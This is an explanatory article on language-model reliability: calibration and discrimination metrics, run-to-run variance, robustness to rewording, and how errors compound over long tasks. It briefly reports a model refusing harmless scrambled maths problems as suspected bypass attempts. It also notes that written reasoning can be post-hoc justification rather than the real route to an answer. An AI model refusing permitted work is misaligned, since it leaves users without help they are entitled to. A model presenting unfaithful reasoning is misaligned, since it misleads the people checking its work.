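# Can language models reason reliably and know when they are wrong?

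## What reliable reasoning and knowing one's errors mean

A large language model is a program that computes what is likely to come next in any text. Developers fit its parameters, a very large set of numbers, to an enormous collection of documents. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such models. They solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, but they also give wrong answers in the same fluent, assured prose as right ones. How far anyone can rely on their reasoning depends on how often it goes wrong and on whether anything signals which answers are wrong.

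### Writing one token at a time

A model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that are mostly shorter than a word and longer than a letter. The vocabulary is fixed and typically holds 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026), a mathematical review. At each step, the model takes in the text so far and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. The program then adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A user's question is the opening part of the text, and the model processes it the same way as the rest.

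The step from scores to probabilities uses a function called the softmax. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a setting that the user or developer chooses. Krishnamurthy works through a toy case with three possible continuations of "The dog chased". The scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car", and at temperature 1 they become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. So the model will usually write "cat", but about one time in ten it will write "car". A lower temperature sharpens the distribution and a higher one flattens it: the formula gives "cat" 0.86 at temperature 0.5 and 0.50 at temperature 2. (The review prints about 0.90 and 0.46 for these two cases, which is a slip in the arithmetic.)

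Each token is a random draw, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Each drawn token also stays in the text, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later token.

The probabilities also describe something narrower than truth. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ made of $T$ tokens, the model's probability of writing that answer is a product,

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

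in which each factor is the probability of one token given all the earlier ones. This is the chance that the model produces that exact string of words. A correct statement in unusual wording can score low, and a popular misconception in its usual wording can score high.

### From chain of thought to reasoning models

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. In Krishnamurthy's example, a model adding 17 + 25 can write "42" directly, or it can first write (10 + 20) + (7 + 5), then 30 + 12, and then 42. Each written step becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next token, so the model can complete in many small steps a computation that it could not complete in one. At first, users had to ask for this with worked examples or a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey,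 traces the technique to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues.

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) separates two assumptions behind reading a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. The first is that the answer depends on the written steps. The second is that the steps are explicit and sound enough to lead an outside checker to the same answer. Either can fail, because a model may settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it, or may leave out a step it needed to reach the answer.

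Developers created reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, with a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned more. "Verifiable" means that an automatic check, rather than human opinion, sets the reward. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the method to two 2024 papers, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3.

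The Chinese company DeepSeek set out one full recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each training question the model writes 16 separate responses, each up to 32,768 tokens long in the earlier part of training. A program then marks the final answers. For a mathematics problem it compares the number in the answer box with the known solution, and for a programming problem it runs the code against test cases. There is also a small formal requirement, a reward for keeping the reasoning and the answer inside their designated tags. Each response's reward $r_i$ is then set against those of its group:

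$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Suppose four of the 16 responses are right, and the reward is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response gets a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of the right responses more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

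DeepSeek did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Nobody showed this first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, how to check its work, but during training its chains of reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens and began to include rechecks, changes of approach and frequent use of the word "wait". The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through further stages, including training on example conversations and human preferences.

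The checking program in this recipe is a verifier, meaning any procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes symbolic verifiers, such as answer checkers, compilers and proof checkers, from learned verifiers, which are trained models, and from mixtures of the two. If a verifier of any kind checks only the final answer, a chain of reasoning with a faulty step still gets the full reward when it reaches the right number. A wrong answer with a warning also gets no more reward than one without, which is part of why training tends to produce overconfidence.

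### Staying on track and noticing a departure

Suppose a model works through a twenty-line calculation and drops a minus sign in line seven. One can ask how often the model makes such errors and what it does after making one. It might recheck the line and correct it, finish but attach low confidence to the result, or decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. It might also carry the wrong sign to the end and present the result like any other.

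That last outcome is an unnoticed error, which the system neither flags nor repairs. A wrong answer given with no sign of doubt is a confident error, usually called a hallucination if the model has invented the content, such as a court case or a citation. In this field, "noticing" and "knowing" mean that some signal an observer can read from the system differs between its right and wrong answers, and they imply nothing about awareness.

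A model can answer most questions correctly without being able to tell which of its answers are wrong. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, compare two imaginary models that are each right 90% of the time. One has low confidence in exactly the 10% of its answers that are wrong, so a user can set those aside and trust the rest. The other model's confidence doesn't distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones, so its user has to treat every answer with the same suspicion.

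Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry have long kept these matters apart. Drawing on their practice, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) divide reliability into four parts in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Consistency (the same behaviour on repeated runs) and robustness (stable performance when conditions change) belong with staying on track. Predictability corresponds to noticing, and means that the system can "recognize when it is likely to fail". Safety concerns how much damage a failure does. They measure reliability separately from the success rate because, they argue, a highly capable system can still be unreliable, and a weaker one can be dependable within its limits.

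A model's ability to notice its own errors matters most when there is no answer key. A key lets someone catch an error even if the model didn't flag it, but with a new proof or an analysis of new data, the model's own signals may be all a reader has for deciding what to recheck. If those signals carry no information, the reader must recheck everything or accept an unknown share of errors, and people doing research at scale will face that choice.

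### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. The other two measures need a confidence for each answer, a number between 0 and 1, which can come from several sources. Stated confidence is the model's written estimate of the probability that its answer is right, as in "I am 80% sure". Answer agreement is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. Confidence can also be computed from the token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that such signals are not interchangeable, since a model can do well on one and badly on another.

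What a model's confidence refers to also depends on when it is asked. Before a reasoning model begins its chain of thought, its confidence can only be about how likely it is to solve a problem like this one. Afterwards, it can be about how likely its particular answer is to be right, given the steps that led to it. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two different probabilities, and a model may reasonably give a high figure for the first and a low one for the second if its reasoning went badly.

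Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Out of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct, in the illustration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. It is a property of many answers together, and no single answer can be calibrated or miscalibrated. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by their confidence, takes the gap in each bin between the share of right answers and the average confidence, and averages the gaps, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by the number of answers in it:

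$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The Brier score dispenses with bins. It goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a paper on judging weather forecasts, and it is the average squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

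$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. If an answer's true chance of being right is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term is fixed once the answer is given, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so stating the true chance gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

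Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this. The name comes from signal detection. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982), a radiology article, explains the area as the chance that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For language models, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes this as how often you would win by betting that the right answer has the higher confidence. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

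### Ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence each time and gets six right. All ten answers fall into one bin, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points. Each right answer adds $(0.9-1)^2 = 0.01$ to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds $(0.9-0)^2 = 0.81$, so the Brier score is $(6 \times 0.01 + 4 \times 0.81)/10 = 0.33$.

If the model instead states 60% on all ten answers, the gap disappears and the Brier score improves to $(6 \times 0.16 + 4 \times 0.36)/10 = 0.24$. The model is now perfectly calibrated on these questions, but its confidence still doesn't show which four answers are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy brings the calibration error to zero while giving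 right and wrong answers identical scores.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% on the six right, 85% on the four wrong | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The AUROC values count a tie as half a win, as is conventional. In the last row, the model is badly overconfident about its wrong answers, but a user who rejected every answer given below 90% confidence would discard all four errors and keep all six right answers. That row also shows how much ECE depends on the choice of bins. The table's figure of 0.37 uses bins ten points wide, but a single bin from 80% to 100% would hold all ten answers and lower the ECE to 0.31.

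The Brier score measures both calibration and discrimination. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The score is the calibration term minus resolution plus uncertainty. The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and the frequency of correct answers. Resolution is large when the success rate differs a lot between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Uncertainty depends only on accuracy and is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ in every row. The first row therefore scores 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33. The third scores 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20, which is better than the second entirely because of resolution.

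Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less interpretable and less useful in deployment because it ignores whether the confidence values themselves are meaningful. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because models often state their confidence on a distorted scale, which does not affect a measure of ranking. Someone deciding whether to act on a single answer needs calibration. Discrimination matters more for finding errors, and it is also harder to add afterwards. Anyone who knew the pattern in the last row could relabel 95% as near certainty and 85% as near certain failure, but no relabelling can separate ten answers that all carry 60%. Guo and colleagues describe several relabelling methods, all of which require a set of questions with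 known answers.

The measures also need a confidence level and a verdict of right or wrong for every answer. Such verdicts are easy to get for short factual questions, code with tests and mathematics problems with known results. A long report or a new scientific argument can be good in many ways and partly wrong in others, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider how to define confidence and correctness for such open-ended text an unsolved problem. Researchers therefore measure how well a model detects its errors mostly on questions with known answers, and have to infer from those how it will do on other questions.

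## How answers vary between runs and wordings

A model that has solved a problem once may fail it on the next run, or when somebody rewords it. An accuracy figure doesn't show this, since it averages over many problems and is often based on one run and one wording of each. A robust model that can solve a word problem also solves it on repeated runs, with other names and numbers, or with an irrelevant sentence added. Two models with the same average accuracy can differ widely in robustness.

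### Right once and right every time

To measure variation between runs, researchers give a model the same problem $k$ times and report two figures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one run succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. For independent runs that each succeed with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

A model that solves a problem with probability $p = 0.9$ on each try will almost certainly solve it at least once in $k = 8$ tries (pass@k = 0.99999999), but the probability that it gets all eight right is only 0.43 (pass^k).

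Whether pass@k or pass^k matters more depends on how the answers are used. A programmer with a good test suite can run a model eight times and keep whichever program passes, so pass@k is the relevant figure for her. A company that lets a model handle every refund request unsupervised depends on pass^k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats pass@k as an optimistic bound on a model's abilities and pass^k as a pessimistic one. It criticises the many papers that report only a single-run success rate, often estimated from just one run.

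Nobody knows the true $p$, so researchers estimate both figures from $N$ recorded runs, of which $c$ succeeded. They take every possible subset of $k$ runs and count how many contain at least one success, or only successes:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}.$$

If a model succeeds in six of eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimated probability of two right answers in a row is 0.54. A problem with no recorded success gets an estimate of zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the true probability may still be above zero. For example, a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) of failing all eight runs.

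### Problems that fail every time

The figure of 43% for eight successes assumes that every problem is equally hard for the model. If a model instead always solves nine problems out of ten and always fails the tenth, its accuracy is still 90%, but pass@8 and pass^8 are also both 90%. For a given accuracy, differences in difficulty always raise pass^k and lower pass@k, because the average of $p^k$ over a set of problems is at least the average $p$ raised to the power $k$. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the corresponding inequalities for runs that share any hidden condition, such as a prompt template or the difficulty of the task. It proposes using the gap between the measured pass^k and the value predicted for independent runs as a warning that the runs are not independent.

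The gap is very large in current tests. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a set of auditing tasks, gives success rates over eight runs for models released this year. The last column below is the single-run rate raised to the eighth power.

| Model | One run | All eight runs | All eight, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
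| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.00 | below 0.001 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.18 | below 0.001 |

Opus 5.5 solved 87% of the tasks at least once in eight tries. If all the tasks were equally difficult for it, the expected figure would be 99.99%. Instead, it solved some tasks every time, others never, and the rest only in some runs. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have nearly the same accuracy, but Gemini solved 18% of the tasks every time, while Kimi solved no task reliably.

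The same contrast between solving a task at least once and solving it every time appears in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Kimi K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but it solved an estimated 17.60% on all 20 runs. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on a single run, with 58.31%, but second on all 20, with 46.89%. In *Bank-World* (2026), which has only 25 banking tasks, a Claude Opus model passed six tasks on all eight attempts and failed eight tasks every time. A Gemini model failed six tasks every time but passed none every time.

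Some failures also recur across models, and repeating the runs does little to help. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested 13 agents (models that act through tools over several steps) three times on each of its analytical tasks. On one class of task, 11 of the 13 agents never got all three attempts right, and the best agent did so on 11% of the tasks in that class.

### Splitting error into a systematic and a random part

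Statisticians have a way to divide the two kinds of failure. The bias of a predictor is the distance between its average answer and the truth, and its variance is the spread of its answers around that average. With a suitable measure of error,

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) had a fixed model answer the same question many times and split its error into bias and variance. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

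Suppose a model picks the right option on a two-option question in 60% of runs. Its average answer is (0.6, 0.4) and the truth is (1, 0), so the squared bias is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$. The variance is 0.48 and the total error is 0.80, so the error-incoherence is $0.48/0.80 = 0.6$. A second model that answers the same six out of ten such questions correctly in every run, and gets the other four wrong, also has an average error of 0.80, but its variance and error-incoherence are both zero.

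The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all from 2025, usually drawing at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and real software repairs (SWE-bench). Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Models reason longer on harder questions, which could have explained this, so the team split each question's responses at their median length. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half but markedly more incoherent.

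Model size had a mixed effect on how random the errors were. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions but as random or more random on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the trend on the hardest questions noisy. Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise while the total number of errors falls.

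Averaging repeated answers reduces variance but not bias, so it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. When Hägele and colleagues averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias did not change.

### Rewording, renumbering and padding

Tests with changed wording predate reasoning models. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, into templates, then varied the names and numbers to make 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models, reported consistent drops in accuracy on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine logical reasoning. They also added clauses that looked relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a problem about the cost of 12 apples might mention that three were green. Adding one such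 clause cut accuracy by up to 65%.

Later work has weakened the renumbering result. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated that part of the test on 20 of the original models, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only eight models. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. After they accounted for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight.

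For two models, gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learnt from the training data. Their re-analysis was also limited by having only 100 original questions, so a modest but real drop can easily fail to reach statistical significance. All 20 models are small by current standards, and the researchers did not retest questions with irrelevant clauses.

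*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tested whether misleading clauses lower accuracy just by making problems longer, and found that neutral padding lowered it by at most 1.6 percentage points. So the drop must come from what a misleading clause appears to mean. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) added irrelevant context to the same 100 problems. Performance collapsed only for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The stronger models also handled most changes in format and phrasing.

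Grade-school problems are now too easy to test the best models well. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) uses harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. It distorts the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some distortions are verbal, such as inserting "not not" before adjectives. Others reverse the words, mix two problems together letter by letter, or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. When a distortion needs decoding, the prompt explains the rule.

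GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Among the open models, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer, which users can at least recognize as a failure. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them.

All the models handled the verbal changes relatively well, and the open models failed mainly when the text was split into single characters. Models read text as tokens, so separated letters are a very different input from the same letters joined into words. Even Gemini's score fell from 99% to 65% when text snaking through a grid ran down the columns instead of along the rows. These drops reflect the difficulty of decoding the text as well as any weakness in mathematics.

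### Fifteen agents, five runs and five paraphrases

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton, whose four parts of reliability the previous section described, measured both kinds of variation on tasks closer to ordinary work. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 assistant tasks that need web browsing and file handling. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the group used only the 26 tasks with verified answers because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

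Each agent attempted every task five times. The temperature was set to zero where possible, so that the model always picked its top-scoring token. Answers still varied, because rounding in the hardware depends on the order of operations and on what else the server is processing, and a tiny difference can change which token scores highest when the scores are close. The researchers also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence.

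They score the consistency of outcomes on each task as $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of successful runs, and average the scores over the tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but the combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only a little. That score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The Princeton group suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. Of the predictability measures, calibration improved noticeably in recent models, but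 discrimination did not improve on GAIA.

Agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but paraphrased instructions less well. In the tracker's table, stability under rewording is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original instructions. Two agents with accuracy near 50% scored 0.96 and 0.76, so the second agent's accuracy was about a quarter lower on the paraphrases.

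The combined score needs careful interpretation because an agent that always fails is rated as consistent as one that always succeeds. This is how the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while the most accurate, at 80.0%, scores 0.85. Predictability is measured with a Brier score, which also depends partly on accuracy. The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is sound, but reliability does rise with accuracy in the same table. All six agents above 65% accuracy score between 0.84 and 0.87 overall, and the other nine score between 0.69 and 0.80.

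Rabanser and colleagues argue that two models with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks that its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails on different tasks each time. This is their reply to the objection that a good enough model would be reliable anyway, which they accept only for a model that is always right.

### Kinds of failure and their proposed causes

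*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys research on reasoning errors and sorts them into three kinds. Fundamental failures come from the design or training of language models and affect many tasks. Application-specific limitations appear in particular areas, such as reasoning about what other people believe. Robustness issues occur when performance looks adequate but changes with small variations in the task. The kinds overlap, and a fundamental weakness often first appears as a robustness issue.

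Many of the examples resemble human biases. Models give different answers when the same facts arrive in another order, when an early number acts as an anchor, or when a question has a different framing. The survey collects several explanations:

- Attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one, spreads too thinly on complex tasks.
- Training to predict the next token favours a likely continuation over a careful deduction.
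- The training text contains human errors of judgement, and later training on human ratings can amplify them.
- Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which makes the order of information matter whatever the training data.

These explanations are mostly hypotheses. Song and colleagues say that researchers usually assess reasoning by looking at a model's outputs on chosen tasks. Many of the studies they cite tested GPT-4 or models of its time, so the reported failure rates are out of date even where the explanation still holds.

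### Pattern matching or ordinary error

Researchers interpret these failures in two ways. Some think a model that fails a reworded problem never worked out the original. It matched the text to similar problems in its training data, and the new wording broke the match. If so, changes should lower accuracy even when they make the problem no harder, and models that score better on standard problems won't necessarily be less affected. Others think these are ordinary errors, which are more common on harder problems and rarer in better models. In that case, the drop in accuracy should depend on how much harder the changes make the problem, and it should shrink as models improve.

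For school mathematics, the evidence now favours ordinary error over pattern matching as the explanation for models' failures. Larger numbers explain part of the drop in accuracy that *GSM-Symbolic* reported, and stronger models are mostly unaffected by the distractions that caused GPT-4o mini to fail. Variation between runs also supports this explanation. A model with no method for a problem should fail it every time, so one that solves it in five runs out of eight has a workable method but applies it unreliably. Pattern matching is still the best available explanation for the results of gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, and for some failures that recur on every run.

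The results on agents support each view only in part. Paraphrasing a task shouldn't make it harder, but some agents still succeed considerably less often on paraphrased tasks, as the first view predicts. Total error has fallen with better models, as the second predicts, but consistency between runs has improved much less.

Memorisation is also hard to rule out for the best models. Golikov and colleagues kept the original numbers and answers of published competition problems, so a model trained on a solution could decode the text and reproduce that solution. New versions of hard problems would test models more strictly. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) generates variants of olympiad-style problems by rephrasing them, renaming their variables, changing their setting or adding distractions, and reports that some variants lower the accuracy of frontier models. It presents these drops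 as examples, so it remains unclear how common such weaknesses are.

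## How errors accumulate over many steps

The steps in a long calculation or a day's programming depend on one another, so a model can get nearly every step right and still fail most of its tasks. The arithmetic is the same as for pass^k in the previous section, but with the steps of one run instead of repeated runs. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this arithmetic to argue that the current kind of language model had no future.

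### LeCun's argument and the replies

LeCun presented the argument in a March 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from the ones before it.) Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the same reasoning to a paper LeCun published in 2022.

Let $e_i$ be the probability that a model goes wrong at step $i$, given that all its earlier steps were right. The probability that all $n$ steps are right is the product of the separate chances, and if the error rate has the same value $e$ at every step, the product becomes a power:

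$$P(\text{all } n \text{ right}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-e_i) = (1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half after 69 steps, to 37% after 100, and to 0.004% after 1,000. With an error rate of 0.1%, it drops below one half after 693 steps, so the more accurate model also fails on a long enough task.

The first equality holds for any process. The pessimistic prediction also assumes that errors are independent, so the risk at each step is the same whatever happened before, and that a single wrong step ruins the answer because the model cannot recover from it.

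Arbuzov, Shvets and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the idea of a uniform risk. They argue that errors cluster at a few "key tokens", roughly 5–10% of a text, where the model commits itself to a fact or a logical step. The rest of the text, such as the end of a stock phrase, almost never goes wrong. For $k$ key tokens among $n$, they write

$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

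If 50 of 1,000 tokens are key, each with a 1% risk of error, and the others carry no risk, the chance of success is 61%, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. But if key tokens stay at 5% of the text, the decay is still exponential, only twenty times slower. A text of 10,000 tokens would contain 500 key tokens, and its chance of success would be 0.7%. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid exponential decay by proposing that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, for example as the square root of its length. They support this with other researchers' findings on how models use long texts, which are indirect evidence at best.

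The other reply is that models do recover from errors. A model may write down a wrong intermediate result, then check and replace it a few lines later, in which case the extra text has lowered the risk of a wrong final answer. Miranda suggests an alternative to LeCun's formula in which a system is either on track or off track. At each step, a system that is on track goes off with probability $e$, and one that is off track returns with probability $r$. In the long run these changes balance, so the chance of being on track settles at $r/(e+r)$. With $e$ = 1% and $r$ = 10%, that is 91%, however long the task. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to data from models that work with an automatic checker, but reports no results yet.

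### The share of errors that goes unnoticed

A small change to LeCun's formula connects it with the question of whether models notice their errors. It is an illustration with made-up numbers and doesn't come from the literature. Suppose a model makes an error at each step with probability $e$. It notices most of these errors and repairs them on the spot, but a share $u$ goes unnoticed and stays in the work. A step then leaves a lasting error with probability $eu$, and

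$$P(\text{success}) = (1-eu)^n.$$

The table uses an error rate of 1% throughout.

| Share of errors unnoticed | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All ($u$ = 1) | 0.004% | 69 |
| One in ten ($u$ = 0.1) | 37% | 693 |
| One in a hundred ($u$ = 0.01) | 90% | 6,931 |

The model makes about ten errors per 1,000 steps in every row, but the rows differ in how many go unnoticed. Success on a long task depends only on the product $eu$, the rate of unnoticed errors. A model that makes errors at 1% of its steps and catches nine out of ten is therefore as likely to succeed as one that makes errors at 0.1% of its steps and catches none.

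The formula makes two optimistic assumptions. The first is that checking never does harm, but a model may also replace a correct step with a wrong one. If that happens at 0.1% of the correct steps, the success rate in the bottom row falls from 90% to 34%. The second assumption is that an unnoticed error has no effect on how likely the next one is. Researchers have tested it directly and found it false for many models.

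### A dictionary and a running sum

A model can fail a long task because it doesn't know what to do or because it makes a mistake while carrying out steps it knows. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) isolates the second kind of failure with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn, the user names one or more words, and the model must look up their numbers and add them to a running sum. If "drive" is 40 and "alone" is −15, and the user names them in that order over two turns, the correct answers are 40 and then 25. The task can run for any number of turns.

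They define the horizon length $H$ as the number of steps at which the success rate has fallen to some level $s$. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, then $p^H = s$, and taking logarithms gives

$$H = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}.$$

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore lets a model complete tasks ten times as long, although this gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of short questions. Sinha and colleagues conclude that slowing progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks. Their calculation depends on the same two assumptions as LeCun's, which they adopt only to make this point.

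Their experiments then showed that step accuracy is not constant. The team tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and allowing no chain of thought. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns, whereas a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have kept it above 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones. In all of them, accuracy on single turns declined as the conversation went on, even though the team judged each turn only by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so earlier mistakes did not count against later turns.

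Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation got longer, since models generally do worse with more text to take in, or because the model read its own earlier mistakes and went on to make more. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length explains part of the decline. Accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of wrong answers. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suspect that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since the most likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors.

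Increasing model size fixed only the first problem. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no mistakes, but they too got worse when it did. Errors do more damage here than LeCun's formula suggests, because the formula assumes that they are independent. An unnoticed error spoils the result and also raises the error rate of later steps.

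Self-conditioning disappeared when the researchers switched on the trained reasoning of the Qwen3 models. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, which may have weakened the models' tendency to continue a text in its existing style. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help the models approach each turn afresh. The researchers read the chains of thought and found that the models did not refer back to their previous answers. They ran this experiment only on Qwen3 models, so other reasoning models may still self-condition.

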